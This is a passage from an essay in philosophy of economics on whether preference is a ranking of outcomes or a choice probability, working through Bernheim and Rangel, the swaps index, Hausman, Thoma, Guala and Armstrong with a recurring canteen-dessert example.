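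Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They hope that a few weak assumptions and enough data will be sufficient, and cite one attempt that starts from a nearly rational decision procedure and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. The dual-system model also relies on a normative assumption, since it identifies Rosa's ranking only by assuming that she takes her best option when she deliberates.

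The difference between two explanations can matter even if no behaviour could ever distinguish them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay by one of the two, discusses a parallel case in physics. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, the data will never favour either, and a physicist can use whichever is convenient. The canteen manager can do the same, because all three explanations give the same forecast of what Ben will take. But a friend who packs Ben's lunch has to decide between fruit and yoghurt, and the explanations differ on which he would be glad to have.

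### Unambiguous choices or the closest ranking

Economists who use people's choices as evidence of what is good for them have to decide what to do with inconsistent ones. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed keeping only the choices that conflict with no others. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the observer separates the options from "ancillary conditions", circumstances that may influence a choice but that the observer considers irrelevant to which option is better, such as where a canteen displays the cake. If a person prefers x to y under all such conditions, the observer ranks x above y. If the conditions change her choice, the observer leaves the two unranked.

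One customer always takes fruit over yoghurt, but takes fruit or cake depending on which is at the front. This customer therefore ranks fruit above yoghurt but has no recorded ranking of fruit and cake. Maya has no recorded ranking of fruit and cake either. Even Jonas, who takes x over y 99% of the time, would have no ranking of the two if the exceptions depended only on irrelevant conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding "suspect" choices, meaning those made when something impairs a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intends. If Maya also takes cake on some days when she isn't in a hurry, discarding the hurried days would still leave both fruit and cake choices. If the dual-system account of her is right, discarding every day on which she chose automatically would leave only fruit. But the observer would have to identify those days by something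 other than her choice of cake.

In 2015, José Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed the swaps index, which uses all of a person's choices to find the strict ranking that fits them best. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a given ranking places above the one she chose, which is the number of swaps needed to move her choice to the top. They average this count over all her choices and select the ranking with the lowest average.

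Suppose someone faces each pair of options equally often and chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and z over x 60% of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three.

| Ranking, best first | Share of choices against it in each pair (x and y, y and z, x and z) | Swaps per choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 30%, 30%, 60% | 0.40 |
| y, z, x | 70%, 30%, 40% | 0.47 |
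| z, x, y | 30%, 70%, 40% | 0.47 |
| x, z, y | 30%, 70%, 60% | 0.53 |
| y, x, z | 70%, 30%, 60% | 0.53 |
| z, y, x | 70%, 70%, 40% | 0.60 |

The index selects x, y, z, which contradicts only her weakest majority. This is reasonable if she has one ranking and makes errors. But her choices could also come from changing tastes, without any errors. In that case, she must hold the selected ranking on only 40% of occasions, and y, z, x and z, x, y on 30% each.

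Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, criticise the index as a measure of how rational a person is. Because the index allows no ties, someone who is indifferent between all options and picks at random gets the worst possible score, although her choices are not irrational. When she chooses between two options at a time, she has 0.50 swaps per choice under every ranking.

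They also object that the index doesn't detect intransitivity. Someone who takes x over y, y over z and x over z 60% of the time each has majorities that form a ranking, but she has 0.40 swaps per choice, the same as the person with circular majorities. Ok and Tserenjigmid's own method distinguishes the two. It treats an option as chosen if its probability is at least a certain fraction of the highest probability on the menu, and checks whether the resulting choices fit a ranking, which may be incomplete. It repeats this for every fraction from just above 0 to 1. The person whose majorities form a ranking passes at every fraction, while the person with circular majorities passes only when the fraction is below about 0.43, where every pair counts as tied.

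These objections concern the score more than the ranking the index selects. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the index recovers the true ranking if the choices come from a random utility model that meets a monotonicity condition. The index can select the wrong ranking when errors are systematic. For Maya, it ranks cake above fruit, because that ranking requires 0.44 swaps per choice and the reverse requires 0.56. For Rosa, it ranks x last, although x is her best option in the dual-system model.

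Bernheim and Rangel's method is safer for someone like Maya, because it leaves fruit and cake unranked instead of ranking them wrongly. The swaps index is more useful for someone like Jonas, whose occasional lapses shouldn't outweigh 99 choices in 100. To choose between the methods, an observer needs some idea of the kind of errors the person makes.

### Whether there is a ranking to recover

All these methods infer a ranking from a person's choices, but she may not have one. Infante and colleagues raise this objection to behavioural welfare economics, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would choose without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this reconstruction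 preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

In their main example, a man called Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. If Joe has a hidden ranking, SuperReasoner's choices should reveal it.

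SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, and no amount of intelligence guarantees an answer. If he concludes that neither dessert is better overall, he still feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is at the front, and he can follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning. His choices can therefore depend on the display, as Joe's do.

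If a truly rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. An arbitrary decision by an imaginary person doesn't show what Joe prefers.

In the dual-system model, people have a consistent ranking whenever they deliberate, which would supply the missing agent. Infante and colleagues reply that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and mainly supports it, so we have no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent ranking by itself.

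Some experiments show that it can be hard to tell which choice is the mistake. Students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational, but neither figure is obviously the wrong one. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they ordered just after lunch. Maya's orders for next week might therefore depend on when she places them, which would make them less reliable evidence of her ranking.

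Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell identical electricity, for instance, it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less for it, and those who choose an expensive tariff have probably misunderstood the prices. The Caltech students who sometimes took a lottery that was worse in every respect are a similar case. In both, the observer can identify the better option without knowing anything specific about the person.

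The objection is also weaker for people who have a judgement of their own. Maya herself thinks that a lunch with fruit is better, so the observer doesn't need to imagine a perfect version of her. Joe has no settled view about cake and fruit. Their choices might look identical, so the observer has to find out what each of them thinks to know whether there is a ranking to recover.

Another reply is to give up completeness. Joe may have no ranking between cake and fruit but still rank both above stale bread, and an observer can try to recover this partial ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's method suits this aim because it leaves some pairs unranked, whereas the swaps index always places one dessert above the other.

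Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker gave a more practical defence in 2001. They consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The three researchers propose estimating how the patient distorts probabilities, correcting for the distortion and choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility. They admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say they know of no better method when someone has to decide with poor data.

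Infante and colleagues reject the idea that this corrects an error. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's example acts as if the step from 99% to 100% were much larger than the step from 10% to 11%. But the experimenter has told her the probabilities, so she has no false belief to correct. Leonard Savage made these choices when he first saw the example, then decided that one of them was a mistake and reversed it. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

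They would accept the doctor's calculation if it were described as what they call regularisation. Economists who study where unemployed people live have to assign one address to people who have two homes or none. They do this to make the data fit the model, and don't claim to have discovered where those people really live. The doctor can likewise adjust the patient's answers to fit expected utility theory, because she needs a consistent basis for her decision. She would then be responsible for the adjustments, and could not justify them by claiming that the patient had those preferences all along.

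## Which of the two should be called preference

Whether the unconscious patient had those preferences all along depends partly on what a preference is. If it is a ranking of outcomes, the survey answers may misrepresent it, but if it is a probability of choosing, they can mislead the doctor only if there are too few of them. Philosophers and economists have defended both definitions, and some think both are wrong.

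### The argument from error

The simplest argument for the ranking definition starts from mistakes:

1. People sometimes choose one option although they prefer another that they know they could have.
2. If preferring an option meant choosing it, nobody could do this.
3. Therefore preferring an option does not mean choosing it.

This works against anyone who equates preference with each single choice, but not against the probability definition. On the rare day when Jonas takes y instead of x, someone who defines preference by probability can say that he still prefers x and has made a slip. The argument therefore needs more frequent mistakes:

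1. A person can prefer one option to another, know that she could have either, and still choose the other more than half the time.
2. If preferring an option meant being more likely to choose it, nobody could do this.
3. Therefore preferring an option does not mean being more likely to choose it.

Maya seems to be such a person. A defender of the probability definition will reply that she prefers cake, and that anyone who says otherwise has assumed the ranking definition. The reply is fair because the meaning of "prefer" is in dispute, so we have to describe Maya's mistake without that word. At the counter she thinks that a lunch with fruit would be better, and after eating the cake she is annoyed with herself. Nobody could learn either fact from the figure of 0.56.

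The probability definition also separates slips from preferences in an odd way. Suppose the canteen moves the cake closer to the till each month, and Maya's share of cake days rises from 44% to 48%, then 52%, then 56%, although she still thinks fruit makes the better lunch. Under this definition, her cake days are slips in the first two months. From the third month, she prefers cake and her fruit days are the slips, only because she now chooses cake more than half the time.

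A defender of the probability definition can avoid this result by never calling a choice a slip and saying only that cake has become more likely. That is consistent, but the definition then separates common choices from rare ones, and a rare choice need not be a mistake, since someone who eats cake only on her birthday still intends to eat it.

### The argument from belief

Other choices go wrong because of a false belief, as when Ben took cake because he thought the fruit had run out. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, quotes Hausman's example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She has only drunk a potion, so his actual options are to die or to elope with her, and he chooses to die. If he could face the scene many times without remembering it, he would presumably take the poison every time. His probability of choosing death over life with Juliet would then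 be 1, so the probability definition doesn't correct for his false belief.

The general argument has four steps:

1. What people choose depends on what they believe about their options as well as on what they prefer.
2. So people with different preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs differ.
3. If preference were the same thing as choice, people who made the same choice would have the same preference.
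4. Therefore preference is not the same thing as choice.

*Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala 2019) illustrates the second step with two diners at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent is there because he likes it best. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but believes it is closed. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman 2011) concludes that preferences are subjective states, which determine choices only in combination with beliefs.

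Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists have to take account of beliefs, but only when they describe a person's options. Preference itself can still be a matter of what the person chooses. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, reports her two conditions for describing options:

- The description has to fit what the person believes about the nature and consequences of the actions open to her.
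- It has to include any feature she perceives that would change her choice.

Under these conditions, Romeo chooses between dying and living without Juliet, and it seems right to say that he prefers to die. Tony isn't choosing between the two restaurants, because he thinks only one is open.

Guala objects that the observer's reasoning is now circular, because inferring a person's beliefs from behaviour requires knowing their preferences, and inferring their preferences requires knowing their beliefs. Hausman adds that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, although an onlooker would see both walk into Bella Napoli. These objections defeat Samuelson's hope of identifying preferences without access to anyone's mind, but Thoma has already given up that hope where beliefs are concerned.

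Beck raises a different objection, to the second condition. For the coffee drinker who has tea before important meetings, an observer has to mention the meeting when describing her options, but not the colour of the cup. Beck argues that the meeting changes her choice because it matters to her. If so, Thoma picks out the same features as someone who asks directly what her preferences respond to, and the two methods differ only in their wording.

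But some features change a person's choice without mattering to her. Suppose Maya usually takes cake when she is in a hurry and fruit when she isn't. Thoma's second condition makes the hurry part of the description of the desserts, so Maya counts as preferring cake when she is in a hurry and fruit when she isn't. If the cake's position on the counter changed her choice, it would become part of the description too. Yet Maya thinks fruit is the better lunch whether or not she is in a hurry, and wherever the cake stands. The two methods agree only if everything that influences a person's choices does so because it matters to her, and the argument from error assumes that some influences work in other ways.

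The economist Decancq points out that beliefs stay fixed in most applied work, and he is unsure how often economists who equate choice with preference go wrong because of beliefs. Maya has no false beliefs about the desserts, so we can't use the argument from belief to determine what she prefers.

### The argument from games

Economists use game theory to analyse situations in which the result depends on what several people do. Lehtinen (2013) explains in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* that, according to Hausman, a game isn't defined unless the players have preferences between outcomes, including outcomes that some of them cannot choose between.

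Suppose Vera picks a restaurant and Will then orders one dish for both of them. Vera has cardinal utilities for the four possible dishes and knows how likely Will is to order each.

| Restaurant | Will's order | Probability | Vera's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | plain pizza | 0.4 | 10 |
| Italian | anchovy pizza | 0.6 | 0 |
| Indian | mild curry | 0.7 | 7 |
| Indian | hot curry | 0.3 | 3 |

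The Italian restaurant has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the Indian one has 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8, so Vera picks the Indian one. If Will's probability of ordering anchovies fell to 0.3, the Italian restaurant's expected utility would rise to 7 and she would go there instead. Vera never gets to choose between the two pizzas, but we can't explain her choice of restaurant without knowing how she ranks them.

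Put as an argument, this becomes:

1. Explaining what a player does requires her preferences between the outcomes of the game.
2. She cannot choose between some of those outcomes, because the choice belongs to someone else.
3. If preference were choice, she would have no preferences between them.
4. Therefore preference is not choice.

The natural reply is that Vera would order the plain pizza if she were eating alone. That works for the choice between pizzas, but some outcomes consist partly of what another person decides. Vera may like it better if Will gives up his anchovies for her sake than if he goes without because the kitchen has run out. She can't choose the first outcome herself, because Will has to decide on it of his own accord. She could make it more likely by dropping a hint, but an observer could infer her ranking from the hint only by knowing what effect she expected it to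 have.

In the same example, Vera needs her own ranking to evaluate the outcomes and Will's choice probabilities to predict them. Even if Will usually orders anchovies out of habit and then regrets it, she should use the figure of 0.6, because she will have to eat what he orders, not what he judges best. The argument therefore shows that game theorists need rankings, but not that they could do without choice probabilities.

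Hausman also objects that explanations become trivial if preferences cover only the options a person chooses between. We could then explain any choice of x by saying that the person preferred x. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that economists who define preference by choice should reject. They can instead explain choices by unifying them, which means showing that many of them follow one pattern. For example, a ranking of ten desserts fixes what a consistent person would take from each of the 1,013 menus that contain at least two of them.

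This answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't favor either definition. Luce's rule covers the same 1,013 menus with only nine free numbers, and those numbers determine probabilities of choosing. Maya's 0.56 alone covers only one menu, so it unifies very little.

### What someone would choose

Defenders of choice have so far appealed twice to what a person would choose, and they have little alternative. Hausman remarks that he has never chosen between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring the toast meant having taken it over the bran flakes, he would have no preference. If it meant never having taken the bran flakes when toast was available, he would prefer the toast to the bran flakes and, by the same reasoning, the bran flakes to the toast.

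Thoma allows for hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. To predict that someone would take the toast, an observer has to assume that the person already has a disposition to take it if he believed he had the choice, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference. His argument shows that the choice definition has to cover more than people's actual choices, but not that it needs a ranking, because a tendency to take cake 56% of the time is also a disposition.

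Defining preference by hypothetical choice might still answer the argument from error. We could say that someone prefers whatever she would choose under good conditions, when she is attentive, informed and not in a hurry. In the dual-system model, Maya always takes fruit when she deliberates, so this definition correctly implies that she prefers fruit, and it still refers only to choices.

One difficulty is that good conditions can remove the reasons for a choice. A customer with only five minutes for lunch may sensibly want a yoghurt she can take to her desk, even though she would have cake if she had time to sit down. So what she prefers in a hurry differs from what she would choose without one. We could instead give her plenty of time to think and ask what she would choose for a day with only five minutes for lunch. But she would then be comparing two ways a busy day might go, and her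 answer would be a ranking of outcomes.

We also need a way to choose the conditions. If we fix a list in advance, such as being rested, sober and given 30 seconds to think, the definition is still about choice. But Maya might meet all of these conditions and still take the cake while thinking that fruit would be better, so the argument from error would apply again. If we then added conditions until she chose the dessert she judges better, the definition would always give the right answer, but only because we had used her ranking to write the list. For someone like Joe, whose choice depends on the display, even perfect conditions might produce no answer.

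### Sen, Hausman and total evaluations

In 1977 Amartya Sen distinguished two things that economists mean by preference. One is a ranking of options by how good they are for the person, and the other is the ranking implicit in her choices. He thought both uses were natural but that economists should not confuse them. According to Lehtinen, Sen objected that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what she ought to do and actual behaviour, and he thought that someone who couldn't tell these apart would be a bit of a fool.

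Hausman rejects both of Sen's meanings. His voter, who cares about a result that won't affect her own life, shows that preference isn't a ranking by personal benefit. The arguments from belief and games are his reasons for thinking that it isn't choice either. In his view, economists use a single concept, which he describes as a total subjective comparative evaluation. He explains the four words as follows:

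- Preferences are evaluations because they rank options in a way that influences choice, however carelessly the person arrived at them.
- They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them.
- They are comparative because they always set one thing against another, as wants and wishes need not.
- They are total because everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing the ranking.

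Sen and Hausman disagree most about whether people can choose against their preferences. Sen thinks they can, out of commitment. In his example, he pulls down the window shade on a plane so that the passenger next to him can play a silly computer game. Hausman replies that if Sen accepts the rules of courtesy, then pulling down the shade is what he most prefers, all things considered. Lehtinen finds this reply unconvincing. In Lehtinen's view, Sen and Hausman agree about which considerations moved Sen and disagree only about how to classify them, and it isn't very plausible that Sen preferred to have the shade down.

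This point makes a large difference to how we describe Maya's choices. If a friend baked the cake and Maya takes a slice out of kindness, although she would enjoy the fruit more, Hausman can reasonably say that she prefers to take the cake, because she would stand by that decision. In the usual example, she takes the cake because of haste, habit or its smell. If those influences too affect her choice by changing her ranking, then she prefers cake on 56 days and fruit on 44, as in a random utility model, and she never chooses against her preference. Beck reads Hausman this way and notes that, on Hausman's account, no one can choose against their preference. Someone who accepts that account can use the arguments from belief and games, but not the argument from error.

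Hausman might avoid this problem because he regards the principle that people choose what they prefer as an idealisation, which people can violate just as they can violate completeness and transitivity. Maya could then prefer fruit, even though the principle would be false of her on 56 days. But in that case, habit and smell influence her choices without going through her preferences, so her preferences aren't total in his sense.

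His main reason for keeping them total is that game theorists need to predict what players will do. Lehtinen quotes him asking, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" In the models of error, Maya's choices also depend on how often she deliberates and on her automatic weights, and Sam's also depend on what he notices. An analyst can predict both of them, but needs to know these numbers as well as their rankings and beliefs.

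Maya's ranking is therefore closer to what Hausman calls an overall evaluation, and is not a preference in his sense. It is a judgement of which lunch is better, and habit and smell also affect what she chooses. He concedes that this is closer to how most people outside economics think of preference. He also accepts, as Lehtinen notes, that the economists' concept is unsuited to akrasia, the philosophers' word for acting against one's better judgement.

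### The case for choice

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a defence of what they called "mindless economics". Hausman quotes their claim that in the standard approach, "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three separate claims in their argument:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
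- The content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.
- A theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

In Maya's case, this means recording her choice probabilities and finding a model that reproduces them, perhaps a random utility model like the one Gul and Pesendorfer studied. The theory would not include what she thinks of her lunch.

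Dietrich and List reject all three claims. The evidence available to a science can grow, as it did when physicists detected the Higgs boson, which their theory had already predicted. Economists who time people's choices already use evidence beyond the choices. A theory can also be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question.

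Ben can be described as taking the dessert he likes most or as taking the one he likes least. By Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, these two accounts are the same theory written in different ways, although they differ on which dessert he would be glad to have.

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental phenomena. They argue that if our best theory of some subject refers to an unobserved thing, we should provisionally accept that the thing exists, as physicists do with electrons. They also compare economics with linguistics. Noam Chomsky pointed out that children make some grammatical mistakes and hardly ever make others, which is hard to explain without assuming some structure in their minds. Similarly, Rosa becomes more likely to choose her best dessert relative to the others whenever the menu grows, which makes sense if part of her behaviour follows a ranking.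 But the argument depends on how good the theory is, and the dual-system model still has little evidence behind it.

We infer choice probabilities, as we do rankings, rather than observing them directly. Maya took cake on 56 days in 100, but someone equally likely to choose either dessert would have about a 14% chance of taking cake at least that often. Even if her daily choices are independent and her probability stays the same, an observer would need to see about 260 lunches with the same share of cake to conclude with 95% confidence that cake is the more likely choice. When people make a decision only once, the observer has no frequency from which to estimate a probability.

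Defenders of choice have reasons besides observability. Beck lists three advantages that Thoma sees in treating the causes of choice as a black box. It keeps economics separate from psychology and neuroscience, it means economists needn't rely on doubtful psychological theories, and it lets them apply one theory to people who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantages. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so an economist can attribute a preference to someone without knowing how her brain produces it.

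Beck also thinks that functionalists can explain more. If we observed the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings, "She prefers coffee to tea" would correctly summarize what she did. But it would be wrong as a claim about the process behind her choices, since the same process would lead her to drink tea before a meeting. This is a problem for anyone who identifies preferences with past choices, but not for Thoma, who can also say that the sentence is wrong, because the coffee drinker would choose tea before a meeting.

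The best reason for the choice definition is that prediction often doesn't require anything else, as when the canteen manager orders desserts.

### Views that reject both definitions

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, and that many different things can produce them. For example, Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, first because of a gut feeling, then after thinking about it, and then out of habit. Guala attributes the same preference to him each time. We can know that Tony has this preference without knowing what produced each refusal, just as we can know that a vase is fragile without knowing how it would crack.

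The account also covers things without human minds. If the members of a hiring committee have rankings like those of Ben and his two colleagues, the committee's votes form a cycle. The voting rule causes this, so helping the members concentrate would not fix it. Hermit crabs that get electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and Guala counts this as a genuine preference. Hausman finds the argument compelling and now limits his own account to people.

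The account is incomplete for Maya, however. Guala notes that some dispositions appear only in the right conditions, or only with some probability. Maya may have a disposition to take fruit that appears only when nothing distracts her, or a disposition to take cake with probability 0.56. Since Tony's habit of refusing pepperoni counts as a preference, her habit of taking cake presumably does too. But Tony would endorse his habit if he thought about it, while Maya wouldn't endorse hers, and calling both habits dispositions doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

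In *What Preferences Really Are*, Erik Angner argues that economists can do without an explicit definition of preference. He treats Hausman's account as a useful model of economic theory, not as a statement of what preferences are. According to Hausman, Angner also objects that cognitive science has refuted the idea that people form preferences by elaborate weighing, and that leading postwar economists refused to explain preferences in mental terms. Hausman replies that an evaluation in his sense can rest on a whim, and that those economists misunderstood their own practice.

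If economists' practice defines "preference", then what counts as Maya's preference depends on which economists we consider. Those who forecast sales use her choice probabilities. Many who study welfare treat her choices as mistakes and look for the ranking behind them. Angner could accept that the word has no single meaning in her case, since economists rarely need one. The canteen manager and the friend who packs her lunch would still have to say which meaning they intended.

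Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and denies that having certain preferences is a fact about a person. He thinks that when we attribute preferences to someone, we take a stance, which is an interpretation adopted for a purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, but Armstrong wants to know which preferences to satisfy. He thinks the interpretation feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. On this view, "Maya prefers fruit" and "Maya prefers cake" are both interpretations, and a friend has a reason to adopt the first.

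A reader called Veedrac objects by comparing preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower numbers, and neither scale is more correct, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, the fact that a person's preferences have many formal models doesn't show that there is no fact about what she likes. Armstrong answers that a generic outside observer would not see any particular set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for people to share an interpretation. Veedrac then asks about an observer who also understood everything about our experiences, and the published exchange ends there.

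Veedrac's last question is about the weak point, which is that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about behaviour. Maya's thought that fruit would be better and her annoyance afterwards are not only behaviour, and an observer who denied them would be wrong about her. We need interpretation to decide whether that thought, rather than the habit that overrides it, should count as her preference.

### Where the disagreement is more than verbal

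An economist who defines preference by choice can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she thinks it better. Beck uses this example to show that the economist isn't contradicting herself, since she uses the word in a technical sense at work. One way to find out how much of the dispute is about words is to stop using "prefer". Everyone can agree that Maya ranks fruit higher and is more likely to take cake. If two people accept both statements and still argue about what she "prefers", they disagree only about the word.

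They may also disagree about what explains her choices, and an experiment could help settle that. Suppose a friend persuades Maya that cake makes the better lunch. If the dual-system model is right and she deliberates on 30% of days, her probability of taking cake rises from 0.56 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If she follows a fixed habit, it stays at 0.56. In the first case her ranking helps cause her choices, even though she usually acts against it. Someone who said that preferences are only choice probabilities, and that no other fact about her was needed to explain her choices, would miss the causal role of her ranking.

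What would justify giving Maya one dessert and not the other is also more than a verbal question. According to Decancq, Hausman thinks that satisfying a preference isn't what makes someone's life better. In an example from Derek Parfit, a person hopes that a sick stranger will recover. If the stranger recovers, the hope comes true, but the person's own life is no better. Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people. When people are well informed and thinking of their own interests, they tend to prefer things because those things are good for them.

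Maya's ranking is decent evidence of this kind, because she knows both desserts and has her own lunch in mind. Her choice probability is worse evidence, since it also reflects where the canteen puts the cake. But her ranking could be wrong. She might overestimate how healthy fruit is, and a friend who knew this would have reason to give her ranking less weight.

People take a preference as a reason to provide something, so using one word for both ideas can make a bad argument look good. A canteen manager might say that most customers prefer cake, that it is good to give people what they prefer, and that the canteen should therefore replace the fruit with more cake. The sales figures support the first statement only if "prefer" means "be more likely to choose", but the second statement is plausible only if it means something like "rank higher". If most customers are like Maya, the canteen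 would be taking away the dessert they think is better.

Reserving "preference" for the ranking makes practical sense when the subject is people who can judge what is better. The other idea already has a clear name, "choice probability", which forecasters can use without losing anything. The ranking has no equally familiar name, and most people outside economics already expect "preference" to mean something that a person can fail to act on. The proposal doesn't suit Guala's hermit crabs, which presumably have no opinion about which shell is better, so their preferences can only be dispositions to choose.
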